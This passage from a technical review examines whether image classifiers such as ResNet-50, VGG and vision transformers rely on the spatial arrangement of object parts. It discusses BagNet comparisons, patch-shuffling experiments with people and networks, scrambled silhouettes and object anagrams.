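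Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, found a more mundane explanation. They studied style transfer, which uses Gram matrices to give one photograph the look of another image, and traced the poor results to residual connections. These connections, which give ResNet its name, add a block's input to its output:

F_l = max(0, R(F_(l−1)) + F_(l−1))

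Here *R* is the calculation the block performs on its input. Because the input *F_(l−1)* is never negative, a large response stays large unless *R* cancels it, and it can grow from block to block. In the deeper layers, a few very large responses dominate the Gram matrix.

The synthesis squares its errors, so the largest entries dominate the total. If one entry should be 1,000 and another 10, being 5% off on the first adds 2,500 to the total error, while missing the second entirely adds 100. The optimiser therefore reproduces a few dominant patterns and does little to match the rest.

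To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the residual connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights, which brought its results much closer to those of a VGG network with random weights. When they added residual connections to a network resembling VGG, the results became worse than those of the original ResNet. They also improved results without changing the network, by applying a function that evens out the responses before computing the Gram matrices. With this correction, some trained networks outside the VGG family produced better results than VGG did with the standard method.

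These experiments assessed how stylised pictures looked, not whether ResNet-50 could classify texturised photographs. They do give a good reason to treat the failure as an optimisation problem. The failure provides little evidence about whether ResNet-50 needs the layout of an object.

### Whether distant parts affect one another

Brendel and Bethge's second test works for any network, because it requires no synthesis. In BagNet, each window contributes to the logit independently of the others. If someone alters two parts of an image that are far enough apart, the combined effect on the logit should equal the sum of the separate effects. For an image *x* and a set of separate alterations *δ_i*,

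L(x) − L(x + Σ_i δ_i) = Σ_i [L(x) − L(x + δ_i)]

The left side is the drop in the logit when all the alterations occur together, and the right side is the sum of the drops when each occurs alone. For BagNet-33, the two sides are equal whenever the alterations are more than 33 pixels apart.

Suppose that hiding a wheel in a photograph of a bicycle lowers the bicycle logit by 3, and hiding the saddle lowers it by 2. If the network simply adds up evidence, hiding both lowers the logit by 5. Another network might gain 1 from the wheel, 1 from the saddle, and 4 from finding the two in the right relation. Hiding either part alone then lowers the logit by 5, because it also removes the evidence from their relation. The separate losses add up to 10, but hiding both parts lowers the logit by only 6.

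Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour. This hid about a quarter of the image and left a gap one square wide between neighbouring masks. They computed both sides of the equation, measured how closely they correlated, and repeated the test with squares of different sizes. They found few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart in VGG-16, and more in the deeper and more accurate networks.

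VGG-16 could use much more of an image than thirty pixels. In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) calculate that its last convolutional features cover 212 pixels, and those of ResNet-152 cover 1,507. Their figure for ResNet-50 is 483 rather than the 427 given earlier because the two versions reduce the image's resolution at different points. A pixel near the centre of a receptive field can influence the unit through many more paths than one at the edge. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) report that this influence falls off from the centre in a bell shape, and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the full one. A network with 212-pixel fields could therefore still combine details mainly over short distances.

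Araujo and colleagues also found that ImageNet accuracy tends to rise with receptive field size, with diminishing returns, and conjectured that large receptive fields are necessary for high-level recognition. BagNet-33 makes this doubtful for ImageNet, at least up to the accuracy it reaches. But the stronger interactions in deeper networks fit the idea that the last few percentage points of accuracy come partly from relations between more distant parts of the image. Those networks also differ from VGG-16 in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the interactions cause the better accuracy.

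The interaction test has two further limits. First, a correlation ignores scale, so it would be perfect even for a far from additive network in which hiding all the squares together always caused exactly half the sum of the separate losses. Second, the test doesn't measure whether the positions of the parts matter. The spatial pyramid described earlier weights regions by their position but can still add up its evidence one region at a time, so it would pass the interaction test and fail a scrambling test. A BagNet that took the maximum window score instead of the average would fail the interaction test but pass the scrambling test. VGG-16 looks similar to BagNet on both tests, which is better evidence than either result alone.

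### Similar scores, errors and important regions

The remaining comparisons use intact photographs or photographs with small parts hidden. Brendel and Bethge first correlated the logits of each BagNet with those of VGG-16. The correlation was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33, where 1 would mean an exact linear relationship. They call this only a first hint, because the correlation doesn't show how either network reached its scores.

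Both networks learned from the same labels, so both should give high scores to the correct class and fairly high scores to similar ones. BagNet also becomes more accurate as its windows widen, which would bring its logits closer to those of any good classifier. BagNet's similarity to another network is therefore best judged against the similarity between two ordinary networks.

For errors, they did include such a reference. They plotted BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy in each ImageNet class against that of ordinary networks, and also plotted VGG-11 against VGG-16. Classes that were hard for BagNet-33 tended to be hard for the others too. But some classes are hard for any method, for example because they closely resemble another class. Agreement on classes also doesn't imply agreement on individual photographs. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and two networks that each miss 10 of them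 have the same accuracy even if they have no misses in common.

The masking comparison is more specific, because it tests whether the same regions matter to different networks. Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's heatmaps to choose the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image. They hid these squares and measured the probability that another network still gave to its leading class. The lower this probability, the more the hidden squares mattered to that network. They repeated the test with four established methods that calculate a heatmap from the tested network's own internal workings. DeepLIFT was the best of the four in every case.

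| Network tested | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

The image regions important to the BagNets were surprisingly similar to those important to the four other networks. BagNet-17's heatmaps located the important regions better than DeepLIFT for all four networks, even though the heatmaps used no information about those networks. BagNet-33's heatmaps did better than DeepLIFT for three and slightly worse for VGG-16.

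Masking doesn't show how the networks combine that evidence. Hiding a bird's head removes evidence from a network that counts beaks and eyes, but also from one that checks whether the head is attached to the body. Brendel and Bethge interpret the higher probabilities in the deeper networks as a sign that these networks take larger spatial relationships into account. That may be right, but a network could also withstand small masks because it has learned more local cues for each class. The probabilities before masking may also differ between networks, which makes the rows harder to compare with one another than the columns.

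All of these comparisons have the same limitation as the visualisations described earlier. When an object's parts are in their usual places, a network that uses their arrangement and one that ignores it will usually give the same answer. Similar outputs can show that the networks perform similarly on such images, but not that they use the same evidence. To test that, researchers need images for which the two strategies should give different answers.

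Geirhos and colleagues made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When VGG-16 classified an image as one of the two objects, its label matched the texture 82.8% of the time. The figure for ResNet-50 was 77.9%, while people overwhelmingly chose the shape. Greater depth does not explain the difference between networks, since AlexNet, which is shallower than either, matched the texture only 57.1% of the time. VGG-16's figure may be somewhat inflated because style transfer usually relies on VGG features to copy the texture.

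The repainted photographs from Geirhos and colleagues, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture, separate ResNet-50 from BagNet more clearly. The earlier figures were for networks trained on the repainted images, but Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks trained only on ordinary photographs. Of these, ResNet-50 reached 16.4% top-5 accuracy on the repainted images and BagNet-33 reached 4.2%. Both did badly, so ResNet-50 also depended on local detail. But it recognised nearly four times as many objects, which suggests that it had learned to use some larger-scale structure that BagNet-33 could not.

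## Shuffled square patches, in networks and in people

Shuffling the squares of a photograph keeps its small details but breaks up its overall shapes, which is roughly the opposite of what repainting does. A network that relies on small details should therefore still classify the shuffled image correctly. Convolutional networks do when the squares are large, but many fail when the squares are small. People do better than most networks at both sizes.

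### Large squares and small squares

In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained five standard networks on ImageNet and tested them on shuffled photographs. They paired each network with a modified copy and used only photographs that both had labelled correctly before shuffling, so a network unaffected by shuffling would score 100%.

| Standard network | Two-by-two grid | Four-by-four grid | Eight-by-eight grid |
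|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 84.4% | 20.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 87.3% | 18.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 18.8% |
| SENet-18 | 98.9% | 75.6% | 14.6% |
| VGG-19 | 99.1% | 81.6% | 15.5% |

ResNet-50 lost only one correct label in 500 when the quarters of each photograph were shuffled. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of hierarchical assembly, at least for photographs in which the cuts run through the object. Some objects fit inside one quarter, so shuffling moves them without rearranging their parts. With the eight-by-eight grid, every network lost about 80% or more of its correct labels.

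In the modified copies, Luo and colleagues permanently set about 90% of the units in the lower layers to zero, which makes fine texture harder to detect. With the four-by-four grid, the modified ResNet-50 scored 65.9%, compared with 87.3% for the standard version. On Geirhos and colleagues' repainted photographs, it scored 21.2%, compared with 15.1% for the standard version. All five pairs showed the same pattern, so the networks that made more use of shape did worse on shuffled images.

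The percentages vary between tests. Averaged over the three grids, Luo and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 68.4%, while the one in Chen and colleagues' test scored 58.04%. Both groups kept only photographs that two networks had labelled correctly, but the groups used different second networks, so different photographs qualified. The two ResNet-50s may also have differed in their training.

Image quality matters too. Zhang and Zhu shuffled photographs that a normally trained ResNet-18 had labelled correctly when intact. The network still classified 84.76% correctly from Caltech-256, whose photographs are fairly large, and 66.73% from Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are only 64 pixels wide before enlargement. Both figures seem to be for the coarsest grid, although the label "Patch-shuffle 1" is ambiguous. Zhang and Zhu attribute the gap to resolution, but the two collections also contain different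 classes, which could explain part of it.

### People and networks on the same photographs

Burgert and colleagues compared networks directly with people. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories and made four altered versions of each photograph: a three-by-three shuffle, a six-by-six shuffle, a smoothed version with less texture, and a greyscale version. Each of the 20 participants saw every photograph only once, either intact or in one altered version, so nobody could recognize a shuffled picture because they had already seen the original.

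In each trial, a small square marked the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds. The photograph then appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise, which limits how long the visual system can keep processing the image. The participant chose one of the 16 category names or a button marked "not clear". Burgert and colleagues gave the same images to 12 networks.

The table shows relative accuracy for people and four of the networks. The two ResNet-50s differ only in their training. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent convolutional network, and CLIP ViT is a vision transformer that learned by matching pictures with captions.

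| | Three-by-three grid | Six-by-six grid | Accuracy on intact images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 93.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 94.0% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 93.6% |

The plainly trained ResNet-50 lost about a sixth of its accuracy with the coarse grid and nearly three quarters with the fine one. People lost 3.5% of theirs with the coarse grid and about a quarter with the fine one. The other eight networks scored between 79.5% and 93.8% with the coarse grid and between 21.7% and 73.0% with the fine one. People had the highest score with both grids, but CLIP's scores fall within the 95% confidence intervals around the human ones.

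The ranking also depends on how Burgert and colleagues scored a network's answers. They added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5. If a network gave a picture of a dog a probability of 0.4 for "dog" and less than 0.1 for every other category, its answer would be counted as wrong. A person with similar doubts could still click on "dog", although some hesitant people may have clicked on "not clear" instead.

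When Burgert and colleagues instead took the category with the highest total, the plainly trained ResNet-50 rose to 88.0% with the coarse grid and 36.1% with the fine one, and ConvNeXtV2 rose to 97.9% and 74.8%. (They label these figures accuracies, but the figures are probably relative accuracies, since otherwise ConvNeXtV2 would have done better on shuffled images than on intact ones.) That puts ConvNeXtV2 slightly above people with the coarse grid and slightly below them with the fine one. Burgert and colleagues report this alternative count for only three networks, not including CLIP, which was already level with people. People do much better than the plainly trained ResNet-50 under either rule, but it is uncertain whether they do better than the best networks.

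Burgert and colleagues mostly used the images that a trained ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens, where too few qualified. This probably made the task easier, because such photographs may contain several strong cues, and all the scores could be higher than for typical photographs. If the selection favoured any network, it should have favoured ResNet-50, so that network's low score with the six-by-six grid is more convincing.

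Jagadeesh and Gardner point out that people are sensitive to how an object's features are arranged, yet people did almost as well when images were shuffled in a three-by-three grid. They can evidently use the arrangement without needing it, perhaps because a dog's face inside one square is enough to identify the dog. Networks that score well on shuffled images may also be able to use the arrangement without needing it.

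Two other experiments found that people tolerate shuffled squares well. In *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations* (2022), which used small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection, people identified every image correctly when the grid size was 16 by 16. None of the networks reached 50% on the transformed images. In *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022), people improved as the blocks grew and made no errors at block sizes of 80 and above. The networks showed a similar trend at different levels of accuracy. Under a different manipulation in the same experiment, the networks did better than people and kept nearly their normal accuracy on some images that looked like noise to people. People's advantage on shuffled squares therefore doesn't extend to every kind of scrambling.

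### How many local features survive the cuts

BagNet-33 labels most ImageNet photographs correctly without any information about how distant features are arranged. Ordinary networks could work in a similar way, even though the plainly trained ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy with the six-by-six grid, because shuffling on that grid also destroys nearly all features that are 33 pixels wide.

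Burgert and colleagues do not calculate how many such features survive, but a rough estimate needs only simple arithmetic. Cutting a 224-pixel image into three or six strips gives squares about 74 or 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window can start at 224 − 33 + 1 = 192 positions along one side of the image. Each 74-pixel square has room for 74 − 33 + 1 = 42 of them, so three squares have room for 126. A window must avoid both the vertical and the horizontal cuts, so the share that survives a three-by-three grid is

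(126 / 192)² ≈ 43%

With a six-by-six grid, each square has room for only five positions along a side, and the share is (30 / 192)² ≈ 2.4%. The same calculation for all three BagNet window sizes gives these estimates:

| Window width | Intact with a three-by-three grid | Intact with a six-by-six grid |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 84% | 65% |
| 17 pixels | 70% | 37% |
| 33 pixels | 43% | 2.4% |

In a six-by-six shuffle, nearly 98% of 33-pixel windows contain a seam, usually between pieces that were not neighbours in the photograph, so even BagNet-33's accuracy could fall steeply. Burgert and colleagues did not test a BagNet, which would have shown how far its accuracy falls.

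The plainly trained ResNet-50's score of 27.6% could therefore come from a network that relies on features about 33 pixels wide and ignores their arrangement, or equally from one that relies on the relations between somewhat larger parts. The score fits less well with a network that uses only very fine texture, because the cuts leave about two thirds of 9-pixel windows intact. But such a network could still score poorly if the seams produced strong evidence for wrong classes.

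The three-by-three grid is a better test of whole-object configuration because it moves most of a large object's parts but leaves many small features intact. The plainly trained ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy on this grid. The 16.8% it lost could be due to the missing configuration or the damaged features, so it is a rough upper limit on how much the network needed the configuration of these objects.

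### The edges that cutting adds

Shuffling also adds straight lines where unrelated pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues took a strip two pixels wide along every seam of a shuffled image and pasted these strips onto the original photograph. The result has the same grid of lines, but all its parts are in their usual places.

| Network | Grid | Lines only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
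| ResNet-50, plain training | Two-by-two | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| | Four-by-four | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| | Eight-by-eight | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | Two-by-two | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| | Four-by-four | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| | Eight-by-eight | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Two-by-two | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| | Four-by-four | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| | Eight-by-eight | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the lines alone do not explain the effect of shuffling. They are right, since every network did worse on the shuffled images than on images with only the lines, but for some networks the lines seem to explain much of the effect. With the four-by-four grid, the ResNet-50 with modern training lost 13.0 points from the lines alone and 16.3 from shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 was far less sensitive to the lines. With the eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone lowered the ResNet-50's score by 44.6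 points and ConvNeXtV2's by only 8.9, yet the two networks scored almost the same on shuffled images.

Burgert and colleagues ran this control with grids of two, four and eight squares a side, and used grids of three and six with people. The lines interrupt the object's contours and cover about 12% of the image in the eight-by-eight version, so the control also does some damage to shape. Feature scrambling avoids this problem because it doesn't cut the image.

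### Transformers under shuffling

Vision transformers offer another way to separate the effect of cutting an image from the effect of rearranging it, because they already divide every image into squares. Many use a 14-by-14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels wide. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shuffled ImageNet photographs and found that transformers from the DeiT family kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did. The transformers were most accurate when the shuffling grid matched their own, even though such a fine grid leaves very little of the object's layout. With matching grids, shuffling moved the transformer's input squares without cutting any of them, so at least some of the loss with other grids must come from the cuts.

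Naseer and colleagues conclude that position information is not crucial for correct classification, since a transformer trained without it still performed reasonably well and tolerated shuffling better. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, found that transformers trained with this information can depend on it heavily. In transformers that add a learned position signal to each square, they identified about 20 internal features that record the square's row or column. They then swapped these features between squares of the same image, leaving the image itself unchanged. Top-1 accuracy fell 24 to 31 percentage points more than in a control where they swapped features between squares at the same position in different images. They did not measure accuracy on shuffled photographs. The two results are compatible, because a network that has learned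 to use position may do worse with false positions than one that never had position information.

### The effect of training

The two ResNet-50s that Burgert and colleagues compared have the same architecture, so the 34-point gap between them with the six-by-six grid must come from training. The plain version trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, with only random cropping and mirroring to vary the images. The modern version trained for 600 passes, with a different optimiser and several more ways of altering the images. Burgert and colleagues suggest that these changes encourage networks to use a wider range of features.

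A less flattering explanation is that modern training includes images that resemble the test images. CutMix, a common technique, pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and changes the label to match the mixture. Random erasing hides a rectangle of the photograph. Both expose the network to incomplete objects with straight edges across them, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity between training and test images may have affected their results.

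The training settings they list are consistent with this concern. All eight networks listed with CutMix scored higher on the six-by-six grid than the four listed without it, but the gap was small between the lowest score with CutMix (43.7%) and the highest without it (42.3%). Burgert and colleagues compiled the list from several sources and warn that no complete record exists. The networks also differ in architecture, size and training data. Training the same ResNet-50 with and without CutMix, and changing nothing else, would be a much better test.

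Similar caution applies to Burgert and colleagues' claim that CLIP closely matches people because it learned from captions. CLIP also trained on 400 million image-text pairs, far more examples than ImageNet contains. DeiT, a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet labels, reached 73.0% with the six-by-six grid, only 2.8 points below CLIP. Captions may help, but they do not seem necessary for a score close to the human one.

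### The dispute over texture and local shape

Burgert and colleagues use their results to challenge the claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. The best-known evidence for that claim is Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Burgert and colleagues object that this experiment measures only which cue a network follows when two cues conflict. A network might follow the more conspicuous cue in such an image and still depend mainly on the other in ordinary photographs. The experiment also leaves out colour as a cue.

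They make three further objections to how Geirhos and colleagues carried it out. First, style transfer copies more than texture, so an image with the shape of a boat and the texture of a chair also contains colours and pieces of contour from the chair. Second, the texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in any network that adds up evidence over the whole image. Third, the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

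In Burgert and colleagues' own test, the plainly trained ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, about as much as it kept with the three-by-three shuffle. It kept 27.6% with the six-by-six shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts.

This comparison has a weakness because the two alterations are not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture score (0.521), while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape score. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle removes more information. Burgert and colleagues accept that their methods reduce each kind of information without eliminating it, but the ranking of shape above texture depends on how much each method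 removes.

Geirhos and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on conflicting cues. After training on ordinary photographs, ResNet-50 did badly on their repainted ones, which contain no second object whose texture could influence the classification. This result doesn't depend on human answers either. Burgert and colleagues could reply that repainting changes colours and small contours too, so the result may also reflect a reliance on local shape.

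Part of the disagreement is about words. Burgert and colleagues count an eye or the edge of a beak as local shape, while Brendel and Bethge count it as a local feature if it fits inside a small window. Under both descriptions, a network can detect small shapes without checking how they fit together across the whole object. For the question of hierarchical assembly, the size of the region over which arrangement matters is more important than whether its contents count as texture or shape.

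That size seems to vary with the object. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Burgert and colleagues found an average relative accuracy of 24% with the six-by-six shuffle and 62% with smoothing. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of classes. The classes least affected by shuffling included corn, zebras, spiders' webs, stone walls and guacamole, most of which have a pattern or surface that is visible in a small square.

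When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and medical images, shuffling generally did less damage than it did with everyday photographs. Smoothing was especially harmful for satellite images, where classes such as fields and residential areas consist largely of repeated patterns, and removing colour was especially harmful for most of the medical collections.

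## Images with the same parts in a different arrangement

A network that labels a scrambled photograph correctly does not need the object's parts to be in their usual arrangement, but it may still have detected that they were out of place. Suppose a network chooses between "violin" and "guitar". The parts of a violin produce a logit of 8 for violin and 5 for guitar, and finding them in their usual arrangement adds 2 for violin. The logits are then 10 and 5 for the intact picture, and 8 and 5 for the scrambled one. The network labels both correctly, and its probability for violin falls only from 99.3% to 95.3%. On such pictures, it would be as accurate as a network that did not use the arrangement at all.

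Baker and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the latency problem, in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. A network may have usable information about shape that barely affects its answers because texture and other cues have more influence. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing the texture, or by making images whose parts favour no particular answer, so that the network can get the answer only from their arrangement.

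### Scrambled silhouettes

To remove texture, Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 40 black silhouettes on white backgrounds, 20 of animals and 20 of manufactured objects. The network's top five labels included the correct one for 13 of the objects and 7 of the animals. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, had found similar success, with about 40% of silhouettes classified correctly, and argued that networks become sensitive to shape as they learn to label photographs.

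Baker and colleagues suspected from the errors that VGG-19 was using short pieces of outline. For a silhouette of a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, the network's top labels included warplane, stretcher and studio couch. These objects have straight edges, but their overall shapes are nothing like a bear's. An electric guitar produced the labels shovel, hatchet and assault rifle.

To test this idea, they scrambled six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, keeping most of the local contours. Ten students then saw these mixed with 24 intact silhouettes, for one second each, and wrote down what each picture showed. The students repeated the task with no time limit.

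| Scrambled object | Students, one second | Students, no time limit | Correct label in VGG-19's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| Hammer | 10% | 0% | Yes |
| Microphone | 40% | 30% | Yes |
| Warplane | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Shirt | 20% | 30% | No |
| Violin | 40% | 80% | Yes |

The one-second scores average 28%, which matches the paper's abstract but not the 23.33% in its main text. With no time limit, the average was 36.67%. Students named about 95% of the intact silhouettes correctly in both rounds. VGG-19 failed only on the shirt, for which its top five labels included the closely related "sweatshirt".

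Six images are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of the silhouettes that VGG-19 can recognise, five successes out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. They weren't a random sample, and whoever rearranged the objects could easily have kept more of the useful contours in some than in others.

The comparison with people is also uneven. VGG-19 had five chances to include the right label, while each student wrote one answer. Every student remarked that the scrambled objects were not real examples of the things they resembled, and one described the violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar". A student who recognised the parts of a hammer might therefore have chosen not to write "hammer". VGG-19 had no equivalent option, because its probability is always divided among the thousand labels it has learned.

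The experiment supports the conclusion that VGG-19 can recognise some silhouettes without using global shape, but not Baker and colleagues' broader conclusion that networks have no access to global shape. The probability of the correct label was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes than for the scrambled ones. The network may have responded to the change in arrangement, as in the violin example, or to the contours that scrambling damaged or created.

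In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the overall shape of the same six silhouettes but giving them jagged, saw-toothed edges. Ten other students still named 91.67% of them correctly after one second. VGG-19 didn't rank the correct label in its top five for any of them, and ranked it 96th on average. Its guesses often included poodles and other curly-haired dogs.

VGG-19 evidently depended heavily on the fine detail of the outline. But the jagged edges also resembled fur, which gave the network evidence for the wrong classes. This could have outweighed any information VGG-19 had about the whole shape, so its errors don't show that it had none. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by members of the same team, repeats that networks "seem to have no access" to global shape, citing these experiments and the team's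 tests on glass ornaments, outline drawings and conflicting textures. Those tests make it likely that global shape has little influence on the networks' answers, but none of them changes only the arrangement of the parts.

### Silhouettes with one half flipped

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged animal silhouettes in a more uniform way. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025), they cut each silhouette along its horizontal midline, flipped the bottom half left to right and rejoined the halves. A wolf facing left might then have its front legs under its tail. The study's data, which Baker (2022) published separately, cover whole, fragmented and rejoined ("Frankenstein") silhouettes.

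The change made the animals harder to recognise for people but not for the networks. Baker and Elder conclude that the networks were insensitive to configuration. They also tested networks with more brain-like designs and training, and these were insensitive to it too.

Unchanged accuracy is better evidence that networks are insensitive to arrangement when the images are silhouettes than when they are ordinary photographs. Photographs usually contain so many cues that losing one rarely changes the label. Silhouettes are hard for networks, so many of their correct answers should be close calls, and some of these should have become errors if the usual arrangement had contributed even a little to the correct label. The networks could still have detected the arrangement, but they can't have relied on it much to label these animals.

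The method leaves large pieces intact. The top half of a wolf still has its head and back in the right places, so the method tests how the two halves fit together, not how the parts within each half are arranged. Doshi and colleagues also object that flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette changes nothing, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration.

### Finding the natural picture

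Jagadeesh and Gardner used a task that required no labels. Observers had to find the natural image in a set whose other images had been synthesised to contain similar complex features in scrambled positions. People do this easily with objects and scenes but not with textures, because a picture of a brick wall still looks like a brick wall after its bricks are rearranged.

Jagadeesh and Gardner then built observer models, which make the same choice by picking the image whose measured responses differ most from those of the other images. Some models used the features of networks trained on ImageNet as the responses, and others used activity in human category-selective cortex, the visual areas that respond more to some kinds of object, such as faces, than to others.

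Suppose a set contains a photograph of a dog and two scrambled versions of it, A and B. The invented distances below measure how much the responses to each pair of images differ.

| Pair of images | Arrangement has no special effect | Natural arrangement has its own effect |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and A | 10 | 14 |
| Photograph and B | 10 | 14 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |

The model can only guess when it uses the distances in the middle column. When it uses those in the last column, it picks the photograph, because the photograph's average distance from the other images is 14 and each scrambled version's is only 12.

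The models built from category-selective cortex could not reliably distinguish natural images from scrambled ones, although the same cortical activity did separate object categories. The networks were similarly insensitive to the difference. Jagadeesh and Gardner conclude that category-selective cortex does not represent whole objects but provides a collection of complex, texture-like features that later processing can use for many purposes.

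However, a model that is sensitive to position can still fail this test, because A and B differ in arrangement from each other as well as from the photograph. A system that recorded the position of every feature precisely could represent all three images as equally different and do no better than chance. The test therefore measures whether the natural arrangement stands out from other arrangements. This is closer to what recognition requires, because registering where a dog's legs are is of little use without treating their normal position as special.

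The networks' failure also calls for more cautious interpretation than the cortical one. The synthesis matches images to a deep network's features, not to the responses of the people in the scanner, so it removes differences that networks of the same kind could otherwise have used.

In the cortical study, people could easily pick out the natural image even though the responses in their visual areas didn't make it stand out, so other parts of the brain must have used the information differently or added to it. Jagadeesh (2022), in his dissertation *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, argues that attention converts the texture-like responses into a form better suited to perceiving objects. Similarly, even if the responses of a network layer don't make natural arrangements stand out, a later stage could in principle extract the arrangement from them, provided that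 the responses still contain it.

*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from individual neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. The macaques saw new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. The neurons responded to both shape and texture, but their activity grouped images by texture more than by shape, about as strongly as the networks did. This supports the idea of texture-like features, although the study compared texture with shape and didn't test arrangement separately.

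*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes experiments that used neurons' responses to steer two image generators, one that tends to produce textures and one that tends to produce objects. The later the visual area, the more the results favoured the object generator. Object structure may not be the only reason, since the generators also differ in design and training, but the trend suggests that "texture-like" describes some visual areas better than others.

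### Object anagrams

Doshi and colleagues created pairs of images in which the same pieces depict different animals. In one pair, 16 squares form a wolf, and the same 16 squares in another order form an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same squares, a network has to use their arrangement to label both correctly.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image so that removing it will bring the image closer to a written description. Doshi and colleagues made one prediction for a wolf, then put the squares in their second order and made another prediction for an elephant. After moving the second prediction back into the original order, they added the two:

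ε = ε_wolf + Π⁻¹(ε_elephant)

Here each *ε* is a prediction of the noise, and Π⁻¹ reverses the rearrangement of the squares. Each step therefore makes the image more like a wolf in one order and more like an elephant in the other. The descriptions were of the animals painted in black on a grey background, so colour and surface pattern do not reveal which animal is shown.

The finished set has 72 pairs covering nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The configural shape score is the share of pairs for which a network labels both images correctly:

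CSS = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x_i) = y_i and f(x′_i) = y′_i]

Here *x_i* and *x′_i* are the two images in a pair, *y_i* and *y′_i* are their correct labels, *f* is the network, and *N* is the number of pairs. The bracketed term is 1 if the network classifies both images correctly and 0 otherwise. Guessing among nine animals would get both images right 1/81 of the time, or about 1.2%, roughly one pair out of 72.

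Requiring both answers to be correct matters because a network that only counted features inside the squares would give both images in a pair the same label. It could label half of all the images correctly and still score zero, because it could never get a whole pair right.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The numbers of pairs in this table follow from their percentages.

| Network | Pairs with both images correct | Configural shape score |
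|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 2 | 2.78% |
| BagNet-17 | 1 | 1.38% |
| BagNet-33 | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 17 | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 44 | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 56 | 77.78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 56 | 77.78% |

The last four networks are vision transformers. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, while SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learned to match images with text. The best networks scored close to the human participants, who saw each image for 750 milliseconds, then saw visual noise for half a second, and then chose one of nine icons.

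ResNet-50 labelled both images correctly in only 12 pairs, but that is three times as many as BagNet-33 and far more than guessing would produce. This is hard to explain if the network is insensitive to arrangement, so something that changed when the squares moved must have affected its answers.

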